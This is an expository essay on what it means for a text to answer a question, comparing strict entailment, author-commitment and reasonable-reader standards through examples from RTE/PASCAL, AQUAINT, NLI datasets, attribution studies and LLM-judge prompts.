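# What counts as given: background knowledge and plausible inference in judging whether a text answers a question

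## What is being asked when we ask whether a text answers a question

A question is answerable from a text when a reader can work out the answer from the text, under some rule about what the reader may add. People seldom state this rule, mostly because they apply one without noticing. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied versions of answerability. It matters in reading tests, in search engines and in AI models that ought to decline a question when the information is missing.

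In early 2006, researchers at Stanford University relabelled a set of short test questions that several groups had written for AQUAINT, a US government research programme on question answering for intelligence work. One item, from the company Cycorp, pairs the one-sentence passage "The Paulsons celebrated their 25th anniversary on June 14, 2004" with the question "Did the Paulsons get married on Flag Day?"

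The natural answer is yes, and a reader has to add two things to get there. One is a fact: Flag Day in the United States is June 14. The other is a step that no almanac can settle, namely that the party fell on the anniversary itself and not on some more convenient day nearby. (June 14, 2004 was a Monday, which helps a little, since people who move a party tend to move it to a weekend. But that is one more thing the passage leaves out.)

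The item's original tags record both additions, marking the source of the answer as "world" and its force as "plausible". The Stanford researchers kept the answer as "likely", a label they reserved for the extremely likely, and traced the doubt to the word "celebrated". The writer probably meant that June 14 was the anniversary, but may have meant only that there was a party. They also showed that the yes no longer follows if the passage adds "even though their anniversary was actually on June 13", although every word of the original sentence is still true.

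### Two separate choices

The general form of the example is that a text plus some background knowledge supports an answer. The *Textual Entailment Search Pilot Task Guidelines* (2009), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for a contest between language-processing systems, require that the text and background knowledge together imply the statement being tested, and that the knowledge alone does not. Under this rule, "Its second flight was absolutely successful", in an article about the Airbus A380, shows that the aircraft made a maiden flight, because anyone knows that a second flight needs a first.

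Without the condition on knowledge alone, any text would answer any question whose answer the reader already knew, and a sentence about lions would establish that Paris is in France. NIST gives the example of a quotation in which a man calls "the problem" man-made and warns of worse damage. The surrounding articles make clear that the problem is melting Antarctic ice. NIST says the quotation does not show that ice is melting in the Antarctic, because the reader needed that fact to understand the man.

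This formula does not specify which knowledge the reader may use or how strong the support must be. Both matter in another of NIST's examples. The source includes the remark that a trial "is expected to start on December 16", and the statement under test is that the defendant went to court that day. NIST required a "no", even though another document in the collection showed that he had. Annotators could not use that document, and because people generally know that trial dates often slip, "expected" is too weak to support the conclusion.

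*Computing relative polarity for textual inference* (Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen, 2006) describes the task along the same two lines. A conclusion may follow "strictly or plausibly", and it may rest on knowledge of language, assumptions about how cooperative speakers behave, knowledge of the world, or a mixture. Either choice can be strict while the other is lenient, as the four short items below show. The two in the top row come from test questions written at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which *Applying First-Order Theorem Proving to PARC Data-set* lists with a tag for each choice. The Paris item comes from *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018).

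| | The step is certain | The step is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of language is enough** | The man had $20 in his pocket. Did he have $10? Yes. | The man had $20 in his pocket. Did he have $40? No. |
| **The reader needs a fact about the world** | There are Algerians in Paris. Are there Algerians in France? Yes. | The Paulsons celebrated on June 14. Did they marry on Flag Day? Yes. |

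If he had $20, he had $10. It is a fair guess that he did not have $40, since the writer would presumably have mentioned the larger sum, but the writer could still add "in fact he had $100" without contradiction. In the Paris item, by contrast, the answer is certain once the reader knows that Paris is in France, though the sentence alone leaves it open to someone who thinks Paris is in Italy.

The Paulsons item requires both an outside fact and a guess, but either can be removed. If the question is changed to whether they married on June 14, the reader no longer needs to know when Flag Day is but must still guess about the party. If the Flag Day question stays and the passage is changed to "The Paulsons married on June 14, 1979", the reader needs only the almanac fact. A judge who forbids outside facts but tolerates reasonable guesses will say that the original passage answers the June 14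 question and that the rewritten passage doesn't answer the Flag Day question. A judge who allows common facts but insists on certainty will reach the opposite verdict in each case.

The two choices are distinct, even though a reader can make any plausible step certain by adding the right premise. If we add "couples hold their anniversary party on the anniversary", the Paulsons certainly married on Flag Day. But that premise is false. The true version includes "usually", so it supports only a probable conclusion, and the doubt has moved from the step into the premise. A generous list of "facts" can therefore make a standard of support more lenient than it appears. NIST's guidelines, for example, count a report of a receding glacier in Kenai Fjords National Park as showing that ice is melting in the Arctic, based on the background "fact" that Alaska is in the Arctic. Much of Alaska is outside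 the Arctic, and the park lies well south of the Arctic Circle.

The line between knowing a language and knowing the world is also blurry. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, point out that it is uncertain whether "Tuesday follows Monday" is knowledge of language or of the world. The Stanford group dropped the distinction from its scored answers because too many cases were uncertain. Some cases are still clear, though, such as the date of Flag Day, which is knowledge of the world.

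### Entailment and the steps short of it

Researchers usually call the text the *premise* and the statement being judged the *hypothesis*. The judge takes the premise as true and assesses whether the hypothesis is true in light of it. In the strict sense, the premise *entails* the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true. In an example from Zaenen and colleagues, the meaning of the words alone guarantees that if Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night, he was in Baghdad on Sunday night.

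*Natural language inference*, or NLI, is the task of sorting pairs of premise and hypothesis under three labels. (Researchers earlier called it recognising textual entailment.) A set of instructions by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), illustrates all three with one premise, a woman on a beach with her feet in the water:

- "The woman is outside" follows from it, and gets the label *entailment*.
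- "The woman is in her living room" conflicts with it: *contradiction*.
- "The woman has brown hair" could be true or false as far as the premise goes: *neutral*.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski note that researchers who build language-processing systems have rarely if ever tested them against the strict definition of "entailment". They have mostly used a looser definition, also adopted in NIST's guidelines, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. A pair labelled "entailment" in a dataset may therefore be one where the hypothesis must be true given the premise, or one where most people would judge it very likely.

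The underlying difference is between deductive and defeasible steps. In a *deductive* step, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, whatever else we learn. For example, "Ed was not able to open the door" entails that he did not open it. In a *defeasible* step, the conclusion is reasonable, but further information could overturn it without making any premise false. Nairn and colleagues observe that readers will justifiably infer from "Ed was able to open the door" that he opened it. But the writer can add "but he kept it closed" without contradiction. Defeasible reasoning is legitimate, and most of what people conclude from a newspaper or a letter, including the Paulsons' wedding date, depends on it.

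### From a named answer to any answer

An entailment test checks whether one given statement follows from a text. Answerability is broader, because it depends on whether the text supports any answer to the question. Defining it requires two choices, which are the knowledge K that the reader may use and the strength of support s that an answer needs. A question is answerable from a text T if there is at least one answer A such that T and K together support A to strength s, but K alone does not.

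For a yes-or-no question, the NLI labels carry over directly. Entailment gives "yes". Contradiction gives "no", which is also an answer, so the beach sentence settles whether the woman is in her living room. Only the neutral label makes the question unanswerable. Some datasets do not separate contradiction from neutral. Nairn and colleagues complain that the PASCAL contest, an influential early test of textual inference, merged "false" and "unknown" into one label, so its "false" label does not distinguish statements the text rules out from statements it has no bearing on.

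An open question is harder because it has no short list of candidate answers. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) describes a two-stage design in which one component extracts a candidate answer and estimates the probability that there is no answer, and a separate verifier checks whether the text entails the candidate. Suppose the question is "When did the trial start?" and the text gives only the expected date, December 16. Rejecting "December 16" shows only that this candidate fails. Calling the question unanswerable also requires the claim that no other candidate would do better.

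That claim is easy to check in a single sentence, but much harder to check in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries that human annotators tried to answer from Wikipedia pages. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, report that its questions come with 131 paragraphs of text on average. They also report that annotators could choose "unanswerable" both when the page held no answer and when the necessary information was spread over more than one paragraph. A question such as how many Indian states have an international border may therefore be labeled "unanswerable" even when all the facts are on the page. Half of the training questions in Natural Questions have this label, but a patient reader might still be able to answer some of them from the page.

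### Why the labels depend on the choices

The people who wrote the AQUAINT questions ran into this problem before they had a dataset. *April 20 meeting at PARC*, a memo from May 2005, records that some of the MIT team's questions might be answered "unknown" from language alone, while world knowledge supplied an answer. The memo also raises the question of whether such items should have several possible answers.

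Stanford's later scheme handled the other choice, how strong the support must be, by keeping five labels (yes, likely, unknown, unlikely, no) and letting users merge them. A user interested in plausible reasoning merges "likely" with "yes" and "unlikely" with "no". A user interested only in strict entailment merges "likely", "unknown" and "unlikely" into "undecided". The text answers the Paulsons question with "yes" for the first user but doesn't answer it for the second. Two people independently labelled each of the 356 questions and agreed on about 71 per cent of them. One set of labels has "likely" or "unlikely" for 90 questions and the other for 109. So for between a quarter and a third of the dataset, whether the text answers the question depends on how the user merges the labels.

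Researchers now often use a language model to judge whether a text answers a question, but their prompts do not agree on one rule. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), which checks claims against documents, a question passes only if the document states the answer or the answer follows directly from stated facts. Questions that need outside knowledge fail, as do doubtful cases. The prompt in *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) allows "widely-known facts" but not speculation. It counts "Who wrote The Road?" as answerable even when no text is supplied, so it also drops NIST's condition that background knowledge alone must not be enough to supply the answer. *DeepRefine* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether a question is answerable from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked triples, but its prompt does not specify which knowledge is admissible or how strong the support must be.

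The Paulsons question fails under the *DecomposeRL* prompt because the date of Flag Day is outside knowledge. Under the *What Makes a Good Query?* prompt, the date is probably allowed, and the verdict depends on whether the guess about the party counts as "speculation". Under *DeepRefine*, we can't know the verdict without running the judge model.

This matters most where a benchmark scores models on when they answer and when they abstain. Suppose one model replies "yes" to the Paulsons question and another replies that the passage does not settle it. If the benchmark admits common facts and plausible steps, the first model is right and the second was needlessly cautious. If it is stricter about either, the same replies get the opposite verdicts. Until someone decides which facts and which steps to admit, the benchmark has no correct labels for such questions, and an overconfidence score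 computed from them has no clear meaning.

Four positions on how to make the choices have real support. Zaenen and colleagues would count only what the text commits its author to, and a little shared knowledge, such as calendars and the location of Baghdad. Korman and colleagues, refining the definition NIST used, count whatever a typical reader would be justified in inferring. Researchers working on "sufficient context" check whether the text holds enough information to settle one definite answer. Some researchers treat sufficiency as a matter of degree. In *Augmenting Researchy Questions with Sub-question Judgments* (2025), for example, a model rates how well a document answers a question from 0 to 5.

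## The view that only what the text commits its author to counts

On this view, a text answers a question only if its author would have to stand by the answer. Zaenen and colleagues proposed this in 2005, after they examined the practice items for the first PASCAL contest and found many labels they could not justify. They took the contest to test understanding of language rather than knowledge of the world, and they wanted to specify what understanding language includes.

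They first distinguish an author's reliability from what she presents as true, which they call the *veridicity* of the content. Someone who writes that the earth is flat presents it as true, and nothing in her words shows that she is wrong. The judge of an inference assumes that the author is trustworthy and considers only veridicity. So the judge should accept "The earth is flat" as answering yes to "Is the earth flat?", even though the claim is false.

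### How an author commits herself

The simplest commitments are entailments of what the author asserts. "Bill murdered John" commits the author to Bill having killed John, because murder is a kind of killing. Negation reverses the entailment, so "Bill didn't kill John" rules out murder, but "Bill didn't murder John" allows that Bill killed him by accident. Matching words is therefore a poor guide to what a text entails. For example, calling someone an alleged spy doesn't commit the author to that person being a spy, though calling them a clever spy does.

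An author also commits herself to what her wording takes for granted. Zaenen and colleagues call this *conventional implicature*, a term they use to cover what many linguists call presupposition. Both "Kerry realized that Bush was right" and "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" commit the author to Bush having been right. Journalists use such constructions to add background. If a report mentions that Hanssen, "who sold FBI secrets to the Russians", could face the death penalty, the reader can answer whether he sold them. Changing "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" to "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" removes the author's commitment to his success.

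The weakest commitments are *conversational implicatures*, which depend on the assumption that a cooperative author says as much as she knows. If Sue says that she has four children, we conclude that she has no more than four. If a reporter writes that some soldiers were killed, we conclude that others survived. Further information could overturn either conclusion, but Zaenen and colleagues count them when the text is a single sentence that doesn't contradict them. They leave out implicatures that depend on the particular occasion, because a test item gives too little context to work them out. An example is what we infer about a job candidate from a letter that praises only his handwriting.

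The view is therefore less strict than it first sounds. It limits the knowledge a reader may add but allows some inferences that are merely plausible, such as the guess that the man with $20 did not have $40.

### The case for the rule

One attraction is that an annotator can learn it. She can ask herself whether the author, if the conclusion turned out to be false, could fairly reply "I never told you that". For one part of the language the rule is even explicit enough to program. Nairn and colleagues, who worked at the same laboratory as Zaenen, went through 400 verbs that take a clause as their complement and recorded what each one commits an author to. About a third carried some commitment. The answer depends on whether the verb sits in a positive or a negative setting:

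| Verb | Positive setting | Negative setting |
|---|---|---|
| manage to | it happened | it did not happen |
| forget to | it did not happen | it happened |
| force to | it happened | open |
| refuse to | it did not happen | open |
| attempt to | open | it did not happen |

Their program works from the outermost verb inwards. In "Ed did not forget to force Dave to leave", the sentence starts out positive, and "not" puts "forget" in a negative setting. In a negative setting, "forget to" means that the thing happened, so Ed did force Dave. That puts "force" in a positive setting, so Dave left. By the same procedure, "Ed attempted to leave" leaves the outcome open because "attempted" is in a positive setting. "Ed refused to attempt to leave" means that Ed didn't leave, because "refused" puts "attempt" in a negative setting, and someone who doesn't attempt to leave doesn't leave.

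Deciding what a text commits its author to still takes judgement. "Ed did not refuse to participate" suggests that he took part, but the author could add that he was not even eligible, so Nairn and colleagues recorded no entailment. Karttunen (2007), in *Word Play*, raises a similar doubt about "didn't hesitate to". Writers who use the phrase clearly present the act as a fact, but the meaning of "hesitate" does not easily explain why, and he wonders whether some of these commitments are conventions of usage rather than entailments. The doubt may not matter much for Zaenen's purposes, since she and her colleagues count both entailments and general implicatures.

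The rule is easy to state, but people may not all apply it the same way, and the closest evidence is indirect. When annotators at Stanford University relabelled the AQUAINT questions, they agreed on 295 of the 356 if only strict entailments counted as "yes" or "no", and on barely more, 301, if "likely" and "unlikely" counted too. However, they had not been taught the commitment rule, which falls between these two groupings because it admits some implicatures that they would have labelled "likely".

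A better argument for the rule is that it keeps a test of reading from becoming a test of what annotators already know. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems*, give an example from the contest's third round, RTE3. The premise reports that an atomic bomb exploded on Hiroshima in 1945, and the hypothesis is that one was dropped there. The wording leaves the hypothesis open, because a bomb can explode without being dropped, but every annotator already knew the answer. NIST's condition on background knowledge would also exclude this item, but the commitment rule excludes it without requiring anyone to work out what readers know.

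The rule also keeps annotators from relying on their own beliefs about whom to trust. In one practice item, a statement said to be from al Qaida claimed that the group had kidnapped an American in Riyadh, and the contest accepted the inference that a US citizen had been kidnapped. Zaenen and colleagues object that the item's author vouches only that the claim was made. We assume that she is trustworthy, but not that the people she quotes are, and "claimed" may even signal that she doubts them.

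This slip is common. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis took 150 RTE3 items labeled "yes", had experts in logic or linguistics judge them again, and concluded that 42 should be "no". In 12 of the 42, the original annotators had taken someone's claim for a fact. In another 8, they had taken an intention for a fact. One of these was about a footballer whom Milan "allowed to leave" in 1987, and the hypothesis was that he left that year. The experts had instructions to be especially wary of missing assumptions, so the count doesn't show how typical readers would judge the items. Zaenen and colleagues might accept the footballer item, since "was allowed to leave" conveys that he left, much as "had the time to read your paper" conveys that the speaker read it.

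### The facts that it lets in

Although Zaenen and colleagues would count only knowledge of language as given, they make exceptions for some facts. Nearly everything we write relies on a shared calendar, units of measurement and ordinary Euclidean geometry, and they see no way to separate these from knowledge of language. They also think it pointless to exclude knowledge that is "commonly available and static", such as that Baghdad is in Iraq. They say it would be good to define this allowance more explicitly, but they do not do so.

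The Paulson example shows how much depends on the missing definition. The date of Flag Day is part of the American calendar, static and easy to find, and the step from the celebration to the anniversary looks like a conversational implicature. So a judge who follows Zaenen and colleagues could well say that the passage answers the question, even though one would expect their position to rule it out. A judge in Finland might not regard the date of Flag Day as common knowledge, and would then reach the opposite verdict under the same rule.

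Zaenen and colleagues found the contest's labels inconsistent on this point. One premise concerns a farmer who had been in contact with cows suffering from "BSE – the so-called mad cow disease". The contest accepted the hypothesis that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease. The premise equates BSE with mad cow disease, but the reader still has to know what BSE stands for. It can also stand for the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination, and the reader can choose correctly only by knowing that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is a disease.

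In the other item, the premise quotes Kurt Cobain, identifies him as the leader of Nirvana, and mentions his "Teen Spirit" coda. The contest rejected the hypothesis that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana. To accept it, the reader has to know that people often shorten the song's title to "Teen Spirit". Zaenen and colleagues ask why an annotator may expand the name of a disease but not the name of a song.

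One defence of the two labels relies on how easily a reader could guess the missing fact, which is not a test that the contest had stated. "Bovine" means "of cows", the initials match, and the premise is about a cattle disease, so even a reader who had never seen the full name could probably guess what it referred to. The Cobain sentence, by contrast, doesn't even establish that "Teen Spirit" is a song. The allowance for static, commonly available facts doesn't settle the matter either, because both names are static and which of them is better known differs between groups such as farmers and teenagers.

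The contest also held that if hippos often come into conflict with people, then hippos attack humans. Zaenen and colleagues reply that a conflict need not be an attack, although someone who knows a lot about hippos might reasonably assume that it is. This seems right, because an author who had written only about conflict could fairly deny having said anything about attacks.

Their objection to the Wal-Mart item is less convincing. The premise is that female employees are suing the company, claiming that it kept them out of management jobs because they were women. The hypothesis is that Wal-Mart is being sued for sexual discrimination. Zaenen and colleagues say that the inference takes specialised legal knowledge, and they ask how discrimination differs from harassment. But keeping people out of jobs because they are women is close to a dictionary definition of sexual discrimination, so a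 reader who didn't see the connection would seem to lack vocabulary rather than legal knowledge.

### How much knowledge the test items need

Later studies found that many test items need outside facts, so these disputes affect more than a few marginal cases. In *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, a note written in 2010, Clark (2018) works through about 20 items from the contest's fifth round. He picked mostly items that require world knowledge and that his own system had got wrong, so we can't use his analysis to estimate how common such items are, but it is more useful for showing what kinds of knowledge readers bring.

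One item needs the same fact that Zaenen and colleagues allowed. The text describes three bombings in less than a week: one south of Baghdad that killed 10 people, one "in the capital" that killed more than 30, and one in Abu Ghraib. To conclude that bombings in Iraq killed more than 40 people, the reader has to place all three in Iraq, add up the deaths, and see that the separate reports describe the three bombings announced at the start. These several steps require only static geography, arithmetic and following the thread of an article, and the author would surely stand by the result.

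In another item, US officials say that North Korea's planned satellite launch is a disguised missile test, and the hypothesis is that the US *fears* a ruse. Clark finds the step from "say" to "fears" largely unwarranted by the text. He can reconstruct it only by adding that countries are generally uneasy about missile tests and that people who try to prevent something often fear it. A judge who follows the commitment rule should reject this item, although it is labelled "yes".

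Clark also lists knowledge that is hard to place on either side. When an article introduces the Brontë sisters and then says that "Emily" wrote *Wuthering Heights*, the reader supplies the surname because writers don't keep repeating it for members of one family. The author plainly relies on this fact about how people write. It is not part of what "Emily" means, and it is hardly a fact about the Brontës.

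LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, give a better idea of how often readers need world knowledge. From 600 RTE5 pairs they discarded those labelled "unknown" and those that a reader could settle mostly through grammar, synonyms, broader terms and working out who is who. That left 108 pairs, which is 18 per cent of the set and a larger share of the pairs with a definite answer. They wrote out the reasoning for each and found 221 statements of world knowledge, which five students sorted into 20 categories.

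Geography was the largest category, with 16.5 per cent of the statements, and arithmetic made up another 6.1 per cent. The allowance for shared measurement and static facts covers these two categories most naturally, but together they account for less than a quarter of the statements. Definitions, at 7.8 per cent, could arguably count as language. Much of the remainder consists of loose generalisations, such as that someone an organisation has welcomed now belongs to it, and these seem very hard to list in advance.

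A few of the statements seem to be more about what the author is committed to than about the world. One text reports that a man named Fitzpatrick pleaded guilty to fraud and making a false report, and the contest treated this as contradicting the claim that he was accused of robbery. To agree, the reader has to assume that the article mentions every charge. LoBue and Yates call this assumption "omniscience", but it closely resembles the inference that Sue has no more than four children.

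Other researchers found higher figures. Clark, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *On the Role of Lexical and World Knowledge in RTE3*, examined 100 items labelled "yes" and judged that the vast majority need significant world knowledge. Of the 150 items they examined, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis accepted 44 as they stood and another 64 only with an added premise.

These figures are not really comparable, because each group separates knowledge of language from knowledge of the world differently. Clark, Murray and colleagues classify the fact that a bear which kills people attacks them as world knowledge. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis treat "buying entails selling" as a missing premise, though one about word meaning. *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007) describes an inference system from Zaenen's own laboratory, the Palo Alto Research Center, that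 automatically adds the sale as part of what "John bought a car" means. These differences weaken the claim that the rule separates understanding language from knowing facts, because people can apply the rule consistently only after someone has decided which facts belong to the language, and specialists decide differently. Zaenen and colleagues concede that the separation is artificial, but defend it as a way to divide the problem into manageable parts.

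A strict standard also rejects many items that annotators accept. Bobrow and colleagues entered their system in RTE3 and had it answer "yes" only when the hypothesis followed from the language. It answered "yes" to 31 items and was right about 25 of them, while the correct answer was "yes" for 410. Much of the gap was due to the program's limitations, such as its failure to match "the Boston team" with "the team from Boston". The 44 out of 150 items that Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis accepted outright are a better guide to what a strict human reader would allow. Such a reader would still reject about 70 per cent of the items that the contest's annotators had accepted.

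The 64 items in the middle suggest a way to recover some of that loss. In one, Philip Morris "makes Marlboro", and the hypothesis is that it owns the brand. Two experts answered yes, if making the product involves owning the brand. A third answered no, because making it doesn't involve owning the brand. All three saw that the "yes" depends on an assumption the text doesn't state, and they differed only over whether to make it. A conditional answer would give the reader the useful part of the "yes" without attributing to the author something she never said.

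### Answering only from the documents

Developers still commonly apply this view when they tell AI models that search manuals, contracts or case files to answer only from the supplied documents. The *DecomposeRL* prompt gives much the same instruction to a model that acts as judge.

Such instructions also aim to make answers traceable to a text, but they can be stricter than Zaenen and colleagues were. Suppose a manual gives a two-year warranty, and a customer who bought the machine on March 3, 2025 asks whether a repair on February 20, 2027 is covered. The answer depends on the calendar, which the manual doesn't explain. A model that took a ban on outside knowledge literally would decline to answer, whereas Zaenen and colleagues would let it say yes.

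The instructions can also be too loose, because telling a model to stay within the documents does not forbid it from presenting a claim that the author only reported as one she made herself. A model that reads the al Qaida report and replies that an American has been kidnapped does this while using only the document.

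## The view that what a reasonable reader would conclude counts

The organisers of the first PASCAL contest, whose labels Zaenen and colleagues criticised, had defined their task by what readers conclude rather than by what authors commit themselves to. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) gives the looser definition of entailment that NIST and most other researchers adopted: a text T entails a hypothesis H when "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". The definition assumes that this human understands the language and has common background knowledge. The contest's annotators applied the same criterion.

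Dagan and colleagues wanted one test useful for search, question answering, summarisation and translation. For question answering, annotators combined a question with a proposed answer to make a statement, so "Who painted 'The Scream'?" became "Edvard Munch painted 'The Scream'". The text was a news report about the recovery of "Norway's most famous painting, 'The Scream' by Edvard Munch". It counted as entailing the statement because any reader would conclude that Munch was the painter.

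The words "most likely" allow inferences that are not certain. One text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The contest accepted this inference, although he could have been badly wounded in May and died the following year. Another text describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent state, and the contest accepted the inference that its national language is Arabic. Annotators were supposed to avoid pairs in which the hypothesis had some chance of being true but was not clearly very likely.

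Dagan and colleagues gave examples of acceptable background knowledge instead of a rule. Annotators could assume that a company has a CEO, that a CEO is an employee and that an employee is a person, but not that Yahoo bought Overture for $1.63 billion. Many of the facts that decide test items, such as which country a city is in or the date of Flag Day, fall between these examples. Most people who know the date of Flag Day would conclude that the Paulsons married on it, but the definition doesn't make clear whether the date is common knowledge.

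### Manning's reply to the stricter view

Christopher Manning, a language-processing researcher at Stanford, defended the looser approach in 2006. In his reply to Zaenen and colleagues, as summarised by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, he opposed prescribing which inferences are allowed in a given context. He wanted annotation tasks that untrained people would find natural, and thought language technology should model the inferences people make in practical settings, including implicatures.

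His examples come from jobs that people want computers to do. A company that sorts its customers' messages might receive "My Squeezebox regularly skips during music playback". The company would like to conclude that the sender has set up the device, a network music player, and can hear music through it, presumably to avoid giving unnecessary setup instructions. A program that collects facts about executives should record that Jorma Ollila has served as Nokia's CEO from the statement that he joined Nokia in 1985 and held several management positions "before taking the helm in 1992". Someone who searches for whether cell phones may affect male fertility should find an article about research suggesting that mobile phones can reduce a man's sperm count, even though the query and the article have only the word "phones" in common.

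In *Robust Textual Inference*, a talk abstract, Manning (2006) describes the aim as drawing conclusions "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires. A human would still reject many conclusions. If we read that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US, we can conclude that the US has farming subsidies, but not that Bush abolished the European ones, even though that claim repeats many words of the text.

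The two sides disagree less about these examples than one might expect. A customer who complains that playback skips can hardly deny having said that the device plays music, and a writer who mentions the abolition of US subsidies assumes that they exist. The commitment rule therefore covers both cases. It probably also covers the fertility search, because the link between sperm count and fertility is static and widely known.

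The Ollila example is harder for the commitment rule. A person can take the helm of a company as its chairman or president, so the author could fairly reply that she never said he was CEO. But a database that left him out would be less useful to almost everyone who consulted it. The best argument for Manning's side seems to be that people who look things up usually want the likely answer, even if the author could technically disown it.

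Later datasets mostly followed Manning, probably in large part because expert judgements are slow to collect. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis needed nearly six months to collect them for just 150 pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, including Manning, released 570,000 pairs in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which people had written in a task based on image captions. The collection was about a hundred times larger than any other of its type, and it allowed a neural network to compete with other methods on natural language inference for the first time.

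Pavlick and Kwiatkowski place this dataset among those that put natural judgements ahead of rigorous guidelines. They also mention evidence that people's inferences are uncertain and depend on context, which makes a fixed list of permitted inferences look less realistic. They think the field has never formally settled the trade-off between a precise definition, which may be impractical, and a natural one, which may be ill-defined. The popularity of the natural approach shows that it is practical, but not that a quick judgement is good enough when someone will act on the answer.

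### Affirming "according to the source"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) applies a reader's standard, called "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS), to sentences that an AI model writes. The model has to supply a source P along with its sentence s. The sentence is attributable to P if a "generic hearer will, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm" the statement "According to P, s". The hearer interprets s relative to a particular time, because a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true in some years and false in others.

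Their main example is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album. A user asks how old he was when it came out, and the model replies "25 years old". The judge first expands this into a full sentence, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The reply fails at this stage if the conversation doesn't make its meaning clear. The judge then checks the source, which gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968. The years differ by 25 and his birthday had passed by November, so a hearer can affirm that, according to the source, he was 25.

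This definition differs from the one by Dagan and colleagues in two ways. First, whoever uses it chooses how strong the support must be, by setting the level of confidence. Second, it concerns what is true according to the source, whereas Dagan's reader infers what is most likely true. Someone who reads that the earth is flat will not infer that it probably is, but she can affirm that it is flat according to that text.

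The phrase "according to" may also help readers notice who is making a claim. Given the report in which al Qaida claimed to have kidnapped an American, a careful reader would hesitate to affirm "According to the report, an American was kidnapped" without adding that al Qaida said so. Here the AIS test comes close to Zaenen's commitment rule, although it relies on a hearer's judgement instead of an analysis of the author's words.

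The definition doesn't list what background knowledge is permitted. Rashkin and colleagues imagine two generic speakers who exchange text and know nothing about each other. They tell annotators to apply the test strictly, without assumptions beyond what the text conveys. Under this instruction, annotators rejected a reference answer that described *Carousel* as a 1945 musical. The year is correct, and a fan of musicals would know it, but the source named the musical without giving the year.

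Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that judges can't avoid using knowledge of the world. In one of their examples, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the judge has to check the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the judge also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the theatrical versions, which the source specifies only for the first film.

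The generic hearer is therefore an idealisation, and real judges can be more lenient or stricter. Rashkin and colleagues employed nine trained annotators in Hyderabad and compared some of their ratings with those of two experts from the research team. When the two groups disagreed, the annotators tended to be more lenient. In one case, the annotators accepted and the experts rejected a model's answer about a charity that John Mayer founded, where the source called the founder only "Mayer". The experts seem too strict here, since the same passage says the charity auctions "John Mayer items". In a similar case, three of five annotators rejected an answer about Ann Veneman because the source called her only "she" and "Veneman".

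### From logical implication to justified inference

Korman and colleagues look for a definition that gives acceptable results in every case, and test each candidate by searching for counterexamples. They start with definitions from logic to show why someone would want a definition that refers to a reader.

The simplest candidate is *material implication*, under which a text T implies a hypothesis H unless T is true and H is false. It fails because any true hypothesis then follows from any text. "Albany is the capital of New York" would entail "Austin is the capital of Texas", although the two are unrelated. Worse, a false text would entail everything, so "Oswego is the capital of New York" would entail "El Paso is the capital of Texas".

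Under *strict implication*, T entails H if T could not possibly be true while H is false. This definition excludes both of these examples, because Texas might have had a different capital whatever is true of New York. But it still fails in extreme cases. A contradictory text can't be true, so it strictly implies every hypothesis. A hypothesis such as "El Paso is or is not the capital of Texas" can't be false, so every text strictly implies it. Real documents do contain contradictions, and a program that followed this definition would take any such document to answer "yes" to every question.

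One can try to repair this by requiring *relevant implication*. Roughly, T must strictly imply H, and the deduction must use everything in T. The sentence about Oswego then no longer implies that El Paso is or is not the capital of Texas, because proving that doesn't require the sentence. But suppose T is a short list of axioms and H is a difficult theorem whose proof uses all of them. T relevantly implies H even if the proof took mathematicians centuries to find or is beyond anyone's ability, but the axioms would not help someone who asks whether the theorem is true.

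Relevant implication is also too demanding, because it excludes the inference from Algerians being in Paris to their being in France. Paris could come to belong to another country, so the first does not strictly imply the second. Requiring that nobody could believe T without believing H would exclude this inference too, since someone who is wrong about where Paris is could believe the first without believing the second.

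The definition by Dagan and colleagues avoids these problems because it depends on what typical readers infer. Typical readers know where Paris is, so they make the inference about the Algerians, but they infer nothing about El Paso from a sentence about Oswego. They also recognize implicatures. From "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived", they infer that some died, though the sentence would be true even if everyone had lived. Korman and colleagues think that this approach is broadly right, but they find several faults in the wording.

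The first fault concerns trivial facts about the reader. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer that she is reading something, but the sentence doesn't entail that. Korman and colleagues therefore require the reader to infer H *from the text*, not from the fact that she is reading it.

That is still too loose. Readers of "All your base are belong to us" infer from its grammar that the author is not a native speaker of English. But the sentence asserts roughly that all your bases belong to us, which has no bearing on the author's first language. So the inference has to run from the content of T to the content of H. This restriction makes sense for entailment, but it is less obviously right for answerability. If the question is whether the author is a native speaker, the bad grammar is good evidence, and a judge has to decide whether such evidence counts as the text answering the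 question.

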